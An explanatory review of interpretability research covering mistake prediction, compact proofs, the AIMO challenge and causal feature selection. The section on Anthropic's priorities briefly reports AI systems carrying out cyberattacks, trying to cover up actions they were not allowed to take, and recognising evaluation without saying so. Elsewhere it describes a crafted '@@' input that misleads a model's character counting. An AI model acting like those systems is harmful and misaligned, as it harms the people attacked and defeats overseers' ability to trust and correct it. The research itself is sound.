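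The researchers also trained probes at many places in the network. Many predicted correctness on familiar inputs, but very few did on shifted ones, and those few were in places where interventions changed the model's answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour, though other researchers have evidence against this.

### Limits of counterfactual simulation

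The method can miss an error that occurs before V. If the model mistakenly stores "Chile" for a city in Peru, moving that state into other prompts will produce "Chile" every time. The score will be high, so the method will predict that the answer is right. Counterfactual simulation is better at catching cases where the model stored the right value but something else in the prompt determined its answer.

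The choice of variable also affects how well mistakes can be predicted. Locations with a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally predicted mistakes better. But once IIA was close to 100%, further improvement didn't help, and some early-layer locations with a high IIA were poor predictors. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes the variables at these early locations easily, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

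Small scoring details also made a large difference. In the shifted price task, counterfactual simulation had an AUC of 0.86 when the researchers extracted a "yes" or "no" from the model's response and checked whether it matched. When they used the probabilities of the first tokens instead, the AUC was 0.62, about the same as for confidence and the ordinary probe.

An AUC of 0.86 still allows many false alarms when mistakes are rare. The model got 9% of the questions with the new currency sign wrong. In 100 such answers, a typical threshold on the score might catch 7 of the 9 mistakes but also flag about 20 of the 91 correct answers.

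The biggest limitation is that someone has to know the mechanism first. The gains were largest where the simple causal model described the whole task. MMLU covers subjects from international law to abstract algebra, and the only mechanism its questions are known to share is that the model picks one of several lettered options. On familiar MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than using the model's confidence. On MMLU and Harry Potter, the relevant variable is at the last token of the prompt, which is also where the ordinary probe takes its input, so the results on these two tasks are little evidence of whether causal features make better inputs for a probe.

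Counterfactual simulation also takes a lot of computing, because the model has to generate an answer for every swap. Using 20 familiar questions takes about 20 times as much computing as generating the answer once. Value probing takes about half as much as generating an answer, but it was usually less accurate. On name identification with Chinese names, its AUC was 0.61, no better than the ordinary probe's. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which can be hard to collect.

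Most of the results are for one model with 8 billion parameters. On the familiar city task, confidence predicted whether Llama-2-13b would be right with an AUC of 0.65, and counterfactual simulation did so with an AUC of 0.88. The researchers didn't run counterfactual simulation on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 because it would have taken too much computing, and confidence already reached 0.90 there. All these models date from 2023 or 2024.

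### Misleading a model that counts characters

Counterfactual simulation can flag an answer only after the model has processed the question. A harder test is to use a mechanism to design an input that will cause a mistake. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues did this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024.

They studied how the model decides where to break lines in text with a fixed width. This is easy for a person who can see the page, but a language model receives only a list of tokens, which aren't labelled with their lengths. In the main example, each line holds up to 50 characters. The current line has used 42, so there is room for "tin" but not for "aluminum". By tracing which internal features affected which others, and then checking the results with interventions, Gurnee and colleagues worked out roughly what the model does:

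1. Attention heads in the first layers estimate how many characters there have been since the last line break, by combining the number of tokens with their lengths.
2. At each line break, the model stores the length of the line that has just ended. This tells it how wide the lines are.
3. Other attention heads, called boundary heads, compare the two numbers. Each of them attends strongly to the previous line break when the current count is slightly below the line width.
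4. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the word the model is about to write. If the word won't fit, the model starts a new line.

A single boundary head isn't precise enough to distinguish every distance from the end of the line. One gives similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain, but other heads respond most at different distances, and together they cover the whole range. After finding the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there must be others. They also replaced the model's stored count with the average state for a different count, which changed where the model broke the line.

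Gurnee and colleagues then looked for a way to disrupt the count. The counting heads normally attend to the last line break, which marks where to start counting. The researchers found that in other kinds of text, some of these heads attended to "@@" instead. This symbol is a separator in programmers' records of code changes, where it can make sense to start counting from it. They therefore expected "@@" to disrupt the count in ordinary prose. They inserted it into the passage about aluminum without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line where one was needed.

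Besides affecting line breaks, inserting "@@" could change the model's answer when the researchers asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

To test whether any meaningless insertion would have disrupted the prediction, they inserted 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most had a moderate effect and left a line break as the most likely next token. A few disrupted the prediction substantially, and most of those were related to code or used as separators. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to have larger effects, as the explanation implies.

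The explanation predicted a mistake that few people would have guessed, which is good evidence that it is at least partly right. But someone who knew nothing about the mechanism could have found the same mistake by trying all 180 strings. Knowing the mechanism made the search much shorter and explained the result. The advantage would be greater for mistakes that depend on long or unusual inputs, since nobody could try them all, but Gurnee and colleagues didn't test this.

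A later experiment suggests that testing a mechanism only on familiar inputs can understate its importance. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), researchers removed a similar representation of the character count from one layer of a language model. This had little effect on line breaks at the usual line widths, but errors grew as the lines got wider.

### Compact proofs

Counterfactual simulation and the "@@" experiment both concern particular inputs, but an explanation of a mechanism can also help to prove that a model is right at least a certain share of the time. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small language models to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check in full. On average, the models were right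 99.92% of the time.

Each model has one layer with one attention head. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the number just below it, so most of its attention goes to the largest number in the list. It then copies that number to the output. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

Gross and colleagues used this explanation to avoid checking every input. Attention produces a weighted average of what each number contributes, so the model's output for a mixed list lies between its outputs for simpler lists, which have the same largest and last numbers but only one other value. For example, the model must be right on (12, 40, 7, 23) if it is right on every list that ends in 23 and fills the first three places with a mix of 40s and 12s or a mix of 40s and 7s. This leaves fewer than 300,000 cases to check.

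Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Because small numbers receive little attention, a proof can treat every number well below the largest as if it were the most harmful of them. In general, the proof assumes the worst about any part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover. The resulting bound is always true, but it may be far below the model's real accuracy.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of calculations |
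|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler lists | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Use the full explanation, with cruder bounds | 34.9% | 2 million |

The last two rows differ in how they combine worst cases. Suppose two parts of the model depend on the last number in the list. The cruder method assumes the worst value for each part separately, even if that requires the last number to be 3 for one part and 60 for the other. The better method first moves most of the last number's effect into one of the two parts, which greatly reduces this contradiction. This doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

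According to the explanation, attention depends only on the size of a number, which is nearly but not exactly true. Among proofs of the same type, and so of about the same length, the guaranteed accuracy also tended to be higher for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation on accuracy and simplicity. This might help address the problem that an overly flexible translation can make almost any algorithm seem to fit a network. A proof based on such a translation would have to cover the translation too, so it would be long if the translation performed most of the computation.

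The main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger models is that small errors can add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a model at once, the errors mostly cancelled out in practice. But they had no short explanation of why, so they had to assume in the proof that the errors reinforced each other, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that this kind of cancellation in networks often has no simple explanation.

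Gross and colleagues also had to design their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but uses one list of features to describe many layers at once. The proof compares the real activations in each layer with the crosscoder's reconstruction of them:

error in this layer ≤ K × error in the previous layer + new error

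K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 2 and every layer added a new error of 1, the bound on the error would be 1 after one layer, 3 after two and 1,023 after ten. With current crosscoders, the bound for a whole model is too loose to guarantee anything, but it can be informative within a single part of a layer.

Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty for such overlaps on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron for each token in one layer, the penalised crosscoder retained 63% of the performance it had with all its features, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This should make shorter proofs possible, but nobody has yet used the method to prove a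 useful bound for a complete language model.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits in image classifiers and prove that each circuit agrees with the full network across a continuous range of inputs, such as every slightly altered version of a picture. The proof covers inputs in that range that researchers haven't tested, but it doesn't show that the network's answers are right.

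### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

All these results depend on tasks that researchers understand well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the important failures that behavioural tests miss. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) describe a planned competition meant to test something close to this on much harder problems. It uses some of the best-performing models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for AI systems that solve olympiad-level mathematics problems.

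Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it correctly, and a type of change to the problem. They predict whether the model will still be right on most of the changed versions. The changes include rewording the problem, renaming its variables, adding irrelevant information and introducing typos. Another change removes a necessary premise, so the correct response is to recognise that the problem has no solution.

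Mathematicians write each solution as a short program so that the problem can be changed. For one problem, the program calculates the answer step by step from a triangle's three side lengths, so the organisers can change the lengths and immediately know the new answer. The organisers planned to use at least eight models and 180 problems, including 30 reserved for the final test.

In examples from Štefánik and colleagues, rewording one problem reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 100% to 60%, and typos in another reduced Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 60% to 30%. Removing a premise reduced Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, from 100% to 10%. The researchers chose these examples to show that such changes can reduce accuracy, so the typical effect may be smaller.

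The organisers also tested two simple methods on a small sample, using an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe that reads the model's internal state at the last token of the problem was right about 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasons was right about 69% of the time. They report margins of 7.5 and 10 percentage points, so the probe may be no better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. The probe's weak performance fits Huang and colleagues' finding that ordinary probes are unreliable under distribution shift. Confidence, however, did better here than it often did in Huang and colleagues' tests under distribution shift.

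Counterfactual simulation would be hard to use in this competition because it needs a simple causal model of how the system solves each problem. The mathematicians' programs could serve as these models, but a language model might reach the same answer in a different way. The rules allow entrants to use output probabilities and other evidence from outside the network, so a winning entry would support the mechanistic approach only if it relied on the model's internal mechanisms and did better than entries that didn't use them.

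The organisers planned to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026, shortly before a workshop on the results. As of 5 December, they don't appear to have released it.

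## Does an explanation have to be causal to predict well?

Huang and colleagues concluded that only features a language model uses can reliably predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, disagree. They found patterns inside neural networks that predict how the networks will behave on a new kind of input, even though disabling those patterns doesn't stop the behaviour and sometimes strengthens it. They trained hundreds of small networks that behave alike on familiar data but differently on new data, then looked inside each network while it processed familiar data and tried to predict how it would behave on the new data.

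### Counting brackets or nesting them

In the main experiment, a network reads a string of brackets and accepts or rejects it. Two different rules fit the training data:

- The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings appear |
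|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | accept | accept | training |
| `(()(` | reject | reject | training |
| `())(()` | accept | reject | final test only |

The last string breaks the nesting rule at its third symbol, because by then it has two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. The training data contained no strings like this, so a network could get every training example right with either rule.

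Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, each with at most about 150,000 parameters. They varied the number of layers (one to three), the number of attention heads, the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. They also varied weight decay, a training setting that keeps shrinking the weights and so tends to remove parts the network doesn't need. Every network classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly.

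They then gave each network 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree. A network that counts should accept them all, and one that checks nesting should reject them all. Many of the networks fell into three clusters. In the counting cluster, 66 networks accepted every string, and 61 of these had only one layer. In the nesting cluster, 28 networks with two or three layers rejected at least 90% of the strings, but only three rejected all of them.

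The 18 networks in the third cluster, all with one layer, accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest, which fits neither rule. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it would be right only 75% of the time. Every acceptable training string begins with an opening bracket, but so do half of the unacceptable ones.

Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the network later learns a better method, which overrides the shortcut on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Many one-layer networks did seem to use the shortcut for a while during training, and all 18 that kept it had trained without weight decay. Every one-layer network trained with weight decay ended up counting. Like the gearbox's unused switch, the leftover shortcut has no visible effect until conditions change.

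Results for the remaining networks, especially those with three layers, were more mixed. The share of strings a network rejected could change by more than 90 percentage points when only the random starting weights or the order of the examples changed.

### Attention heads that track nesting

Each network produces its answer at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues examined which brackets each attention head attends to from that marker. They call a bracket a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones in the string up to and including it. In `())(()`, only the third bracket is a violation.

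They call a head hierarchical if its attention separates the violations from the other brackets in at least 80% of the strings that contain both. Nearly all of these heads were of two types:

- A violation-detecting head attends mainly to the violations.
- A sign-matching head attends to violations if the last bracket is one, and to the other brackets if it isn't. In `()))` it attends to the last two brackets, and in `())(()` to everything except the third.

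Li and colleagues predicted that a network with at least one head that was hierarchical on familiar strings would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings. But 32% of the networks that rejected most of the test strings had no such head. Some networks were also easy to predict, which makes the 96% less impressive. For example, every two-layer network with the strongest weight decay rejected most of the test strings.

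A forecaster who knows how each network was trained might predict just as well as one who has a causal explanation. Li and colleagues compared how well three predictors distinguished nesting networks from the others, as measured by AUC.

| Predictor | Randomly held-out networks | Networks from a held-out training setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
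| Number of layers, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings predicted best until the test compared only networks with the same number of layers and weight decay. Only the number of heads could then differ, and it had no significant effect on which rule a network learned, so the settings were almost bound to do no better than guessing. Still, the other two rows show that a network's internal patterns contain information that its training settings don't.

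The first column includes the one-layer networks, which are easy to classify because they never have hierarchical heads and never nest. The second column leaves them out, so the fall from 0.85 to 0.73 doesn't necessarily mean that the heads became less informative.

The general attention statistics include the average position each head attends to and how much attention goes to the end of the string. Nobody designed them to detect nesting, yet they predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. The interpretable pattern is therefore only one of several that predict the rule.

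### Disabling the heads

Li and colleagues tested whether the heads cause nesting by forcing every head in a network to spread its attention equally over all earlier tokens. In networks with violation-detecting heads, this reduced the share of test strings rejected, so those heads seem to support the nesting rule. In networks with sign-matching heads, it increased that share, so those heads seem to suppress the rule. Disabling one head at a time gave similar but weaker results. Although the two types of head seem to have opposite effects, they predicted nesting about equally well.

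A part of a system can predict a behaviour that it suppresses. Among passenger cars, powerful brakes are a sign of a high top speed because manufacturers fit them to fast cars, but brakes only slow a car down. This is a causal fork, in which the decision to build a fast car leads to both the engine and the brakes. Similarly, whatever leads a network to learn nesting might also produce sign-matching heads. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either side effects of learning to nest or parts that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They don't think the heads are leftovers from early training, because weight decay makes the heads more common.

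The result is less striking because the forecasts used heads that Li and colleagues had identified on familiar strings, whereas they found the suppression by sorting heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attend to violations on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, disabling attention tended to reduce nesting whichever type a network had. So the heads behind the forecasts seem, on the whole, to have supported the rule. Finding the suppressing heads would require first running the network on unfamiliar strings, which would already reveal the outputs to be forecast.

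The experiment also reveals a weakness in the usual causal tests. Disabling all the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). Someone who tested only familiar strings might conclude that the patterns hardly matter. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup circuits that compensate for the damage on familiar strings but are unreliable on others.

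### Turning statements into questions

A second experiment used 79 larger networks, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a network should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. In the training sentences, these are always the same word.

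The rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

Li and colleagues looked for early attention heads that concentrate on the main clause's auxiliary just before the network writes the question. Their figures imply that 45 of the 59 networks with such a head (76%) favoured the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, compared with 8 of the 20 networks without one (40%). About two-thirds of all networks favoured that rule, so knowing whether a network has such a head improves a forecast only moderately. The networks differ essentially only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, so their training settings can't explain the association.

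Disabling the heads changed the networks' average preference for the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point. This suggests that a pattern can predict a behaviour without causing it. The evidence is better than the bracket experiment's because the researchers used the same heads for the forecast and the causal test. It still isn't conclusive, since a backup circuit could have hidden the effect of disabling the heads.

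### Realism and instrumentalism

Li and colleagues describe their approach as instrumentalist. Instrumentalists in the philosophy of science hold that theories are for predicting observations and that their concepts don't have to correspond to anything real, while realists hold that successful theories describe things that exist, such as quarks. An instrumentalist about minds may deny that beliefs and desires are real inner states but still use them to predict what a person will do. Li and colleagues similarly think "this network represents nesting" can be a useful hypothesis for predicting its behaviour, whether or not anyone finds the part that does the nesting.

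They also argue that other sciences learn a lot from correlations, and that interventions can mislead. Geneticists use correlations to connect inherited traits such as red hair and tolerance of painkillers. Editing a gene to test its effects can activate p53, a gene that suppresses tumours. Cells with a defective p53 response are then more likely to survive the experiment, so researchers may mistake the effects of that defect for the effects of their edit. Disabling one part of a neural network may similarly disrupt other parts.

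A realist can reply that a correlation may disappear when the population changes. If we add lorries to the sample of passenger cars, powerful brakes are no longer a good sign of a high top speed. Someone can predict this by knowing how engines and brakes work, but not from the correlation alone. Li and colleagues' results include another example. They also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time and doesn't have these attention heads. Every LSTM rejected more than 60% of the test strings, so taking the lack of hierarchical heads as a sign of counting would have led to the wrong prediction for all of them.

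Holding out some training settings doesn't answer this objection, because all the networks still shared the same architecture, task and training data. Even among transformers, the missed cases show that a network can follow the nesting rule without a detectable hierarchical head. Earlier research had shown that a transformer can check nesting with almost uniform attention.

The conflict with Huang and colleagues is smaller than it seems, because the two groups predict different things. Li and colleagues predict which rule each of many networks will follow, while Huang and colleagues predict which of one language model's answers will be wrong. A head in a network is there for every input, so its presence can't be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Predicting errors within one model requires something that varies from input to input, such as the causal variables that Huang and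 colleagues tracked.

When predicting the behaviour of many networks, looking for a shared trace, such as an attention pattern, can be more practical than finding a causal explanation. Researchers would have to investigate each of the 270 networks separately to work out its mechanism, while software can quickly check them all for the pattern. But Li and colleagues could validate the pattern only because they had many similar networks and could observe how each handled unfamiliar strings. Nobody has hundreds of independently trained copies of a leading language model. Li and colleagues also expect individual heads to matter less in larger models, which would make such patterns harder to find.

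Searching for patterns that predict behaviour can also turn up coincidences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it hadn't corrected for the number of places tested. Méloux and colleagues warn that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce explanations of networks with random weights that are as plausible as their explanations of trained networks. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. Li and colleagues' tests on held-out networks are a step in this direction.

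### The doctor neuron

Causal evidence doesn't guarantee good predictions either. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a network that translates English into Spanish. The sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope" doesn't reveal the doctor's gender, but the Spanish translation has to use the masculine "el" or the feminine "la". Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man, and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that, when active, makes the network write "el". The neuron could be detecting doctors or men, so the researchers can't predict from this finding alone whether it would make the network write "el" for a female doctor.

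| Person in the sentence | If the neuron detects doctors | If the neuron detects men |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | active | active |
| Woman who isn't a doctor | inactive | inactive |
| Female doctor | active | inactive |
| Man who isn't a doctor | inactive | active |

Only the first two rows can occur in the training data, and the two readings agree on both. Activating the neuron artificially doesn't distinguish the readings either, because the network writes "el" under both. The experiment shows how the neuron affects the output but not what activates it. A researcher could therefore be right about the neuron's causal role and still make the wrong prediction about a female doctor.

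The difference matters to anyone checking the network for bias. If the neuron detects doctors, the network is inferring a person's gender from their profession. If the neuron detects men, the network may only be expressing a gender that the sentence has already made clear. Researchers need sentences like those in the last two rows to tell which explanation is right. Earlier experiments showed that several algorithms can fit the same network, and here a single neuron has two possible explanations.

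Lee and colleagues propose three standards for explanations of neural networks. An explanation should be falsifiable, meaning that a test could show it to be wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning that repeated analyses find the same mechanism and the explanation still holds outside the training conditions. It should also be predictive, so that researchers can use it to anticipate which inputs will cause trouble.

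They argue that many current explanations don't meet these standards. An intervention on one feature often changes several behaviours, or works on one input but not on a similar one. Several features may also appear to control the same behaviour. In one case they cite, a feature found with a sparse autoencoder was associated with refusing requests in chat conversations but didn't generalise to ordinary web text.

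### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards a complete understanding of neural networks' mechanisms. It planned to break a network into understandable components and describe how they interact to produce its behaviour, but a complete account proved difficult to achieve. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was now concentrating on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

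Anthropic wants to monitor models' internal activity directly, partly because reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

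The team also has more misbehaviour to investigate. AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The team still needs to find out what caused particular incidents, and it also hopes to anticipate how training will affect future models' behaviour.

Building tools that translate a model's internal activity into text has been easier than explaining that activity completely. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, which consists of two language models. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstructions, so descriptions that leave out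 important information tend to score badly.

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised it was being evaluated without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with other methods, which was necessary because nothing in the training directly rewards a description for being true. Two models trained together could in principle settle on wording that the second can decode but that would mislead a person.

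Anthropic uses monitors based on similar tools in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A useful translation of one activation leaves out how the rest of the network produced it.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made during 2025. The team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress with experiments.

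Some researchers are more hopeful about complete accounts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, revisits the image classifier InceptionV1, in which many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks run out of neurons and pack unrelated concepts together, which would make individual neurons a poor guide to the mechanism. Cammarata blames most of the confusion on flaws in the network's architecture and on weak research tools. After making ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same network size and training data, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

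He believes researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, though he presents his broader argument as a working hypothesis. If he is right, a complete account may be more achievable than Anthropic's experience suggests. Researchers would still have to test their interpretations on unfamiliar inputs, because the hypothetical doctor neuron would also look easy to interpret on its training data.

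## Do predictors restricted to causes hold up better on ordinary data?

Governments, hospitals and businesses mostly make predictions from tables of data about people. The causal advice for these predictions is to use only causal features, meaning columns that are causes of the quantity to be predicted. The usual reason, given in the survey *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024), is that such features tend to stay stable from one domain (such as a region, a school or a group of patients) to another. In theory, a predictor based on all the direct causes has the lowest worst-case error if the target's own mechanism doesn't change. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested the advice on 16 prediction tasks, and it didn't improve accuracy on any of them.

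### Sorting the columns

The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each one, Nastl and Hardt trained models on some domains and tested them on another. They also sorted the columns, using published research and help from a medical practitioner:

- **Causal:** the column almost certainly affects the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects the column.
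- **Arguably causal:** all the causal columns, plus those that might affect the target or that both affect it and respond to it.
- **Anti-causal:** the target almost certainly affects the column, and the reverse is hard to argue.
- **All:** everything in the table, including columns with no obvious causal link to the target.

| Task | New domain | All columns | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
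|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | people without a high-school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Diabetes | different racial groups | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Hypertension | overweight and obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Voting | the US South | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Death in hospital | patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

The diabetes task shows how strict the sorting is. Only four columns count as causal: education, sex, marital status, and whether the person has smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Marital status is included because research links marital stress to diabetes. Body mass index is one of 13 columns classed as only arguably causal, along with income, diet, drinking and exercise. Obesity is a well-known risk factor for diabetes, but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. The six anti-causal columns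 include high blood pressure, high cholesterol, past strokes and health insurance, which people with diabetes have more reason to buy. The state and the year of the survey fit none of these groups. Age, a major risk factor for the most common type of diabetes, isn't in the data.

### All the columns won

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. On all 16 tasks, the models trained on every column had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the familiar and the new domains. Models trained on the arguably causal columns did at least as well as those trained on the strictly causal ones on every task.

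The size of the advantage varied a lot. Nastl and Hardt's plots of accuracy in the new domain cover about 20 percentage points for income but less than two for diabetes and unemployment, so the choice of columns can't have mattered much for those two. The results also held when Nastl and Hardt used balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight. Ordinary accuracy is a crude measure when an outcome is rare, because a model can be right about 95% of the time by predicting that nobody is unemployed.

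On seven of the tasks, the models with only causal columns predicted the same outcome for almost everyone. These models had learned very little, so the comparison is less informative about stability. For diabetes, for example, they had only education, sex, marital status and smoking history, which we wouldn't expect to be enough for a diagnosis. The arguably causal columns are a fairer test of the advice to use only causes as predictors, and models using them performed much closer to those using all the columns.

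Nastl and Hardt didn't find that causal features made up for their lower accuracy with a smaller drop in accuracy in new domains. On seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all the columns than with only the causal ones. The drop was smaller with the causal columns only for deaths in hospital, because the model predicted that everyone would survive. With the arguably causal columns, the drop was indistinguishable from the drop with all the columns on 15 of the 16 tasks.

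Adding the anti-causal columns to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks that had such columns, even though these columns should have been the most likely to mislead, for the same reason that umbrellas can be a misleading sign of rain. On those tasks, models that used only the anti-causal columns did no better in familiar domains than giving everyone the same answer, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. One likely reason the columns still helped is that a clue too weak to change any prediction alone can change some predictions when combined with other clues. If high blood pressure raised the chance of diabetes from 10% to 25%, the best guess from blood pressure alone would still be "no" for everybody, but the same clue could change the guess to "yes" for someone who was also obese and inactive.

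Automatic methods didn't help either. On the eight tasks with enough training domains, neither invariant risk minimisation nor any of four other causally motivated training methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal columns. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes on only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run it, and the PC algorithm did so on four of 14. For diabetes, the only cause PC returned was high blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt consider an effect. Another discovery method, run on a sample of 1,000 people, returned being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

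These methods might still succeed with cleaner data. To run PC on a mixture of categories and measurements, for example, Nastl and Hardt had to divide each measurement into five bins, which discards information. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) describes a rule-learning method that selected more causal features than its non-causal counterpart on four of six real datasets, though finding more causes doesn't guarantee better predictions.

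Nastl and Hardt might also have put some columns in the wrong group, so they repeated the comparison with single columns added or removed, and with 500 random subsets of columns for each of 14 tasks. Some subsets beat the full set on only one task, predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. All of those subsets left out one of the clearest causes in the study, the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. However, the mix of skills differed greatly between the training schools and the new ones, so the training data may have included little or nothing on the skills tested in the new schools.

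### Missing causes and stand-ins

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that these results don't contradict causal theory, because the data don't meet its assumptions. They went back to three tasks where the causal columns had done especially badly: income, voting and public health insurance. Nastl and Hardt had published plots of how much each column's relation to the target changed between domains. Many of the largest changes were in columns labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, while the relation hardly changed for many non-causal columns.

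Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that hidden causes affected both the columns and the target. There is a third possibility, because invariance applies to the full set of direct causes, not to each one separately. Place of birth could affect income in the same way everywhere and still predict it differently in New England, if immigrants there tend to have more education than immigrants elsewhere.

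Hidden causes are probably the bigger problem, and a small example shows why they favour using every column. Suppose that:

- Y := X + U + noise
- W := U + noise

U might be age, which is missing from the data, and W might be how grey a person's hair is. In training, X and U are independent, and X, U and both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. Grey hair doesn't affect Y, but it helps predict U, so the best linear predictor is X + W/2. In a new domain where people are older, the mean of U rises by d. The mean squared error there is 2 + d² using X alone and 1.5 + d²/4 using X and W.

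| Shift in U | X alone | X and W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.5 |

The non-causal column improves the prediction in the familiar domain and makes it degrade less when conditions change. This matches both of Nastl and Hardt's main findings. The column would stop helping if people in the new domain dyed their hair, which is the kind of change the advice to use only causes is meant to guard against.

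*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) offers hidden causes as its main explanation for Nastl and Hardt's results. In one of its simulations, Y rises with X within every environment, but a hidden cause differs so much between environments that Y seems to fall with X in the pooled data. Ordinary regression and invariant risk minimisation both learned the wrong direction. Giving the regression statistics about each environment, such as the average of X, was enough to recover the right direction. Adding a column that reflected the hidden cause reduced the error further.

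They also repeated Nastl and Hardt's comparison on eight of the same tasks. The table shows average accuracy in the new domains.

| Method | Causal columns | Arguably causal | All columns |
|---|---|---|---|
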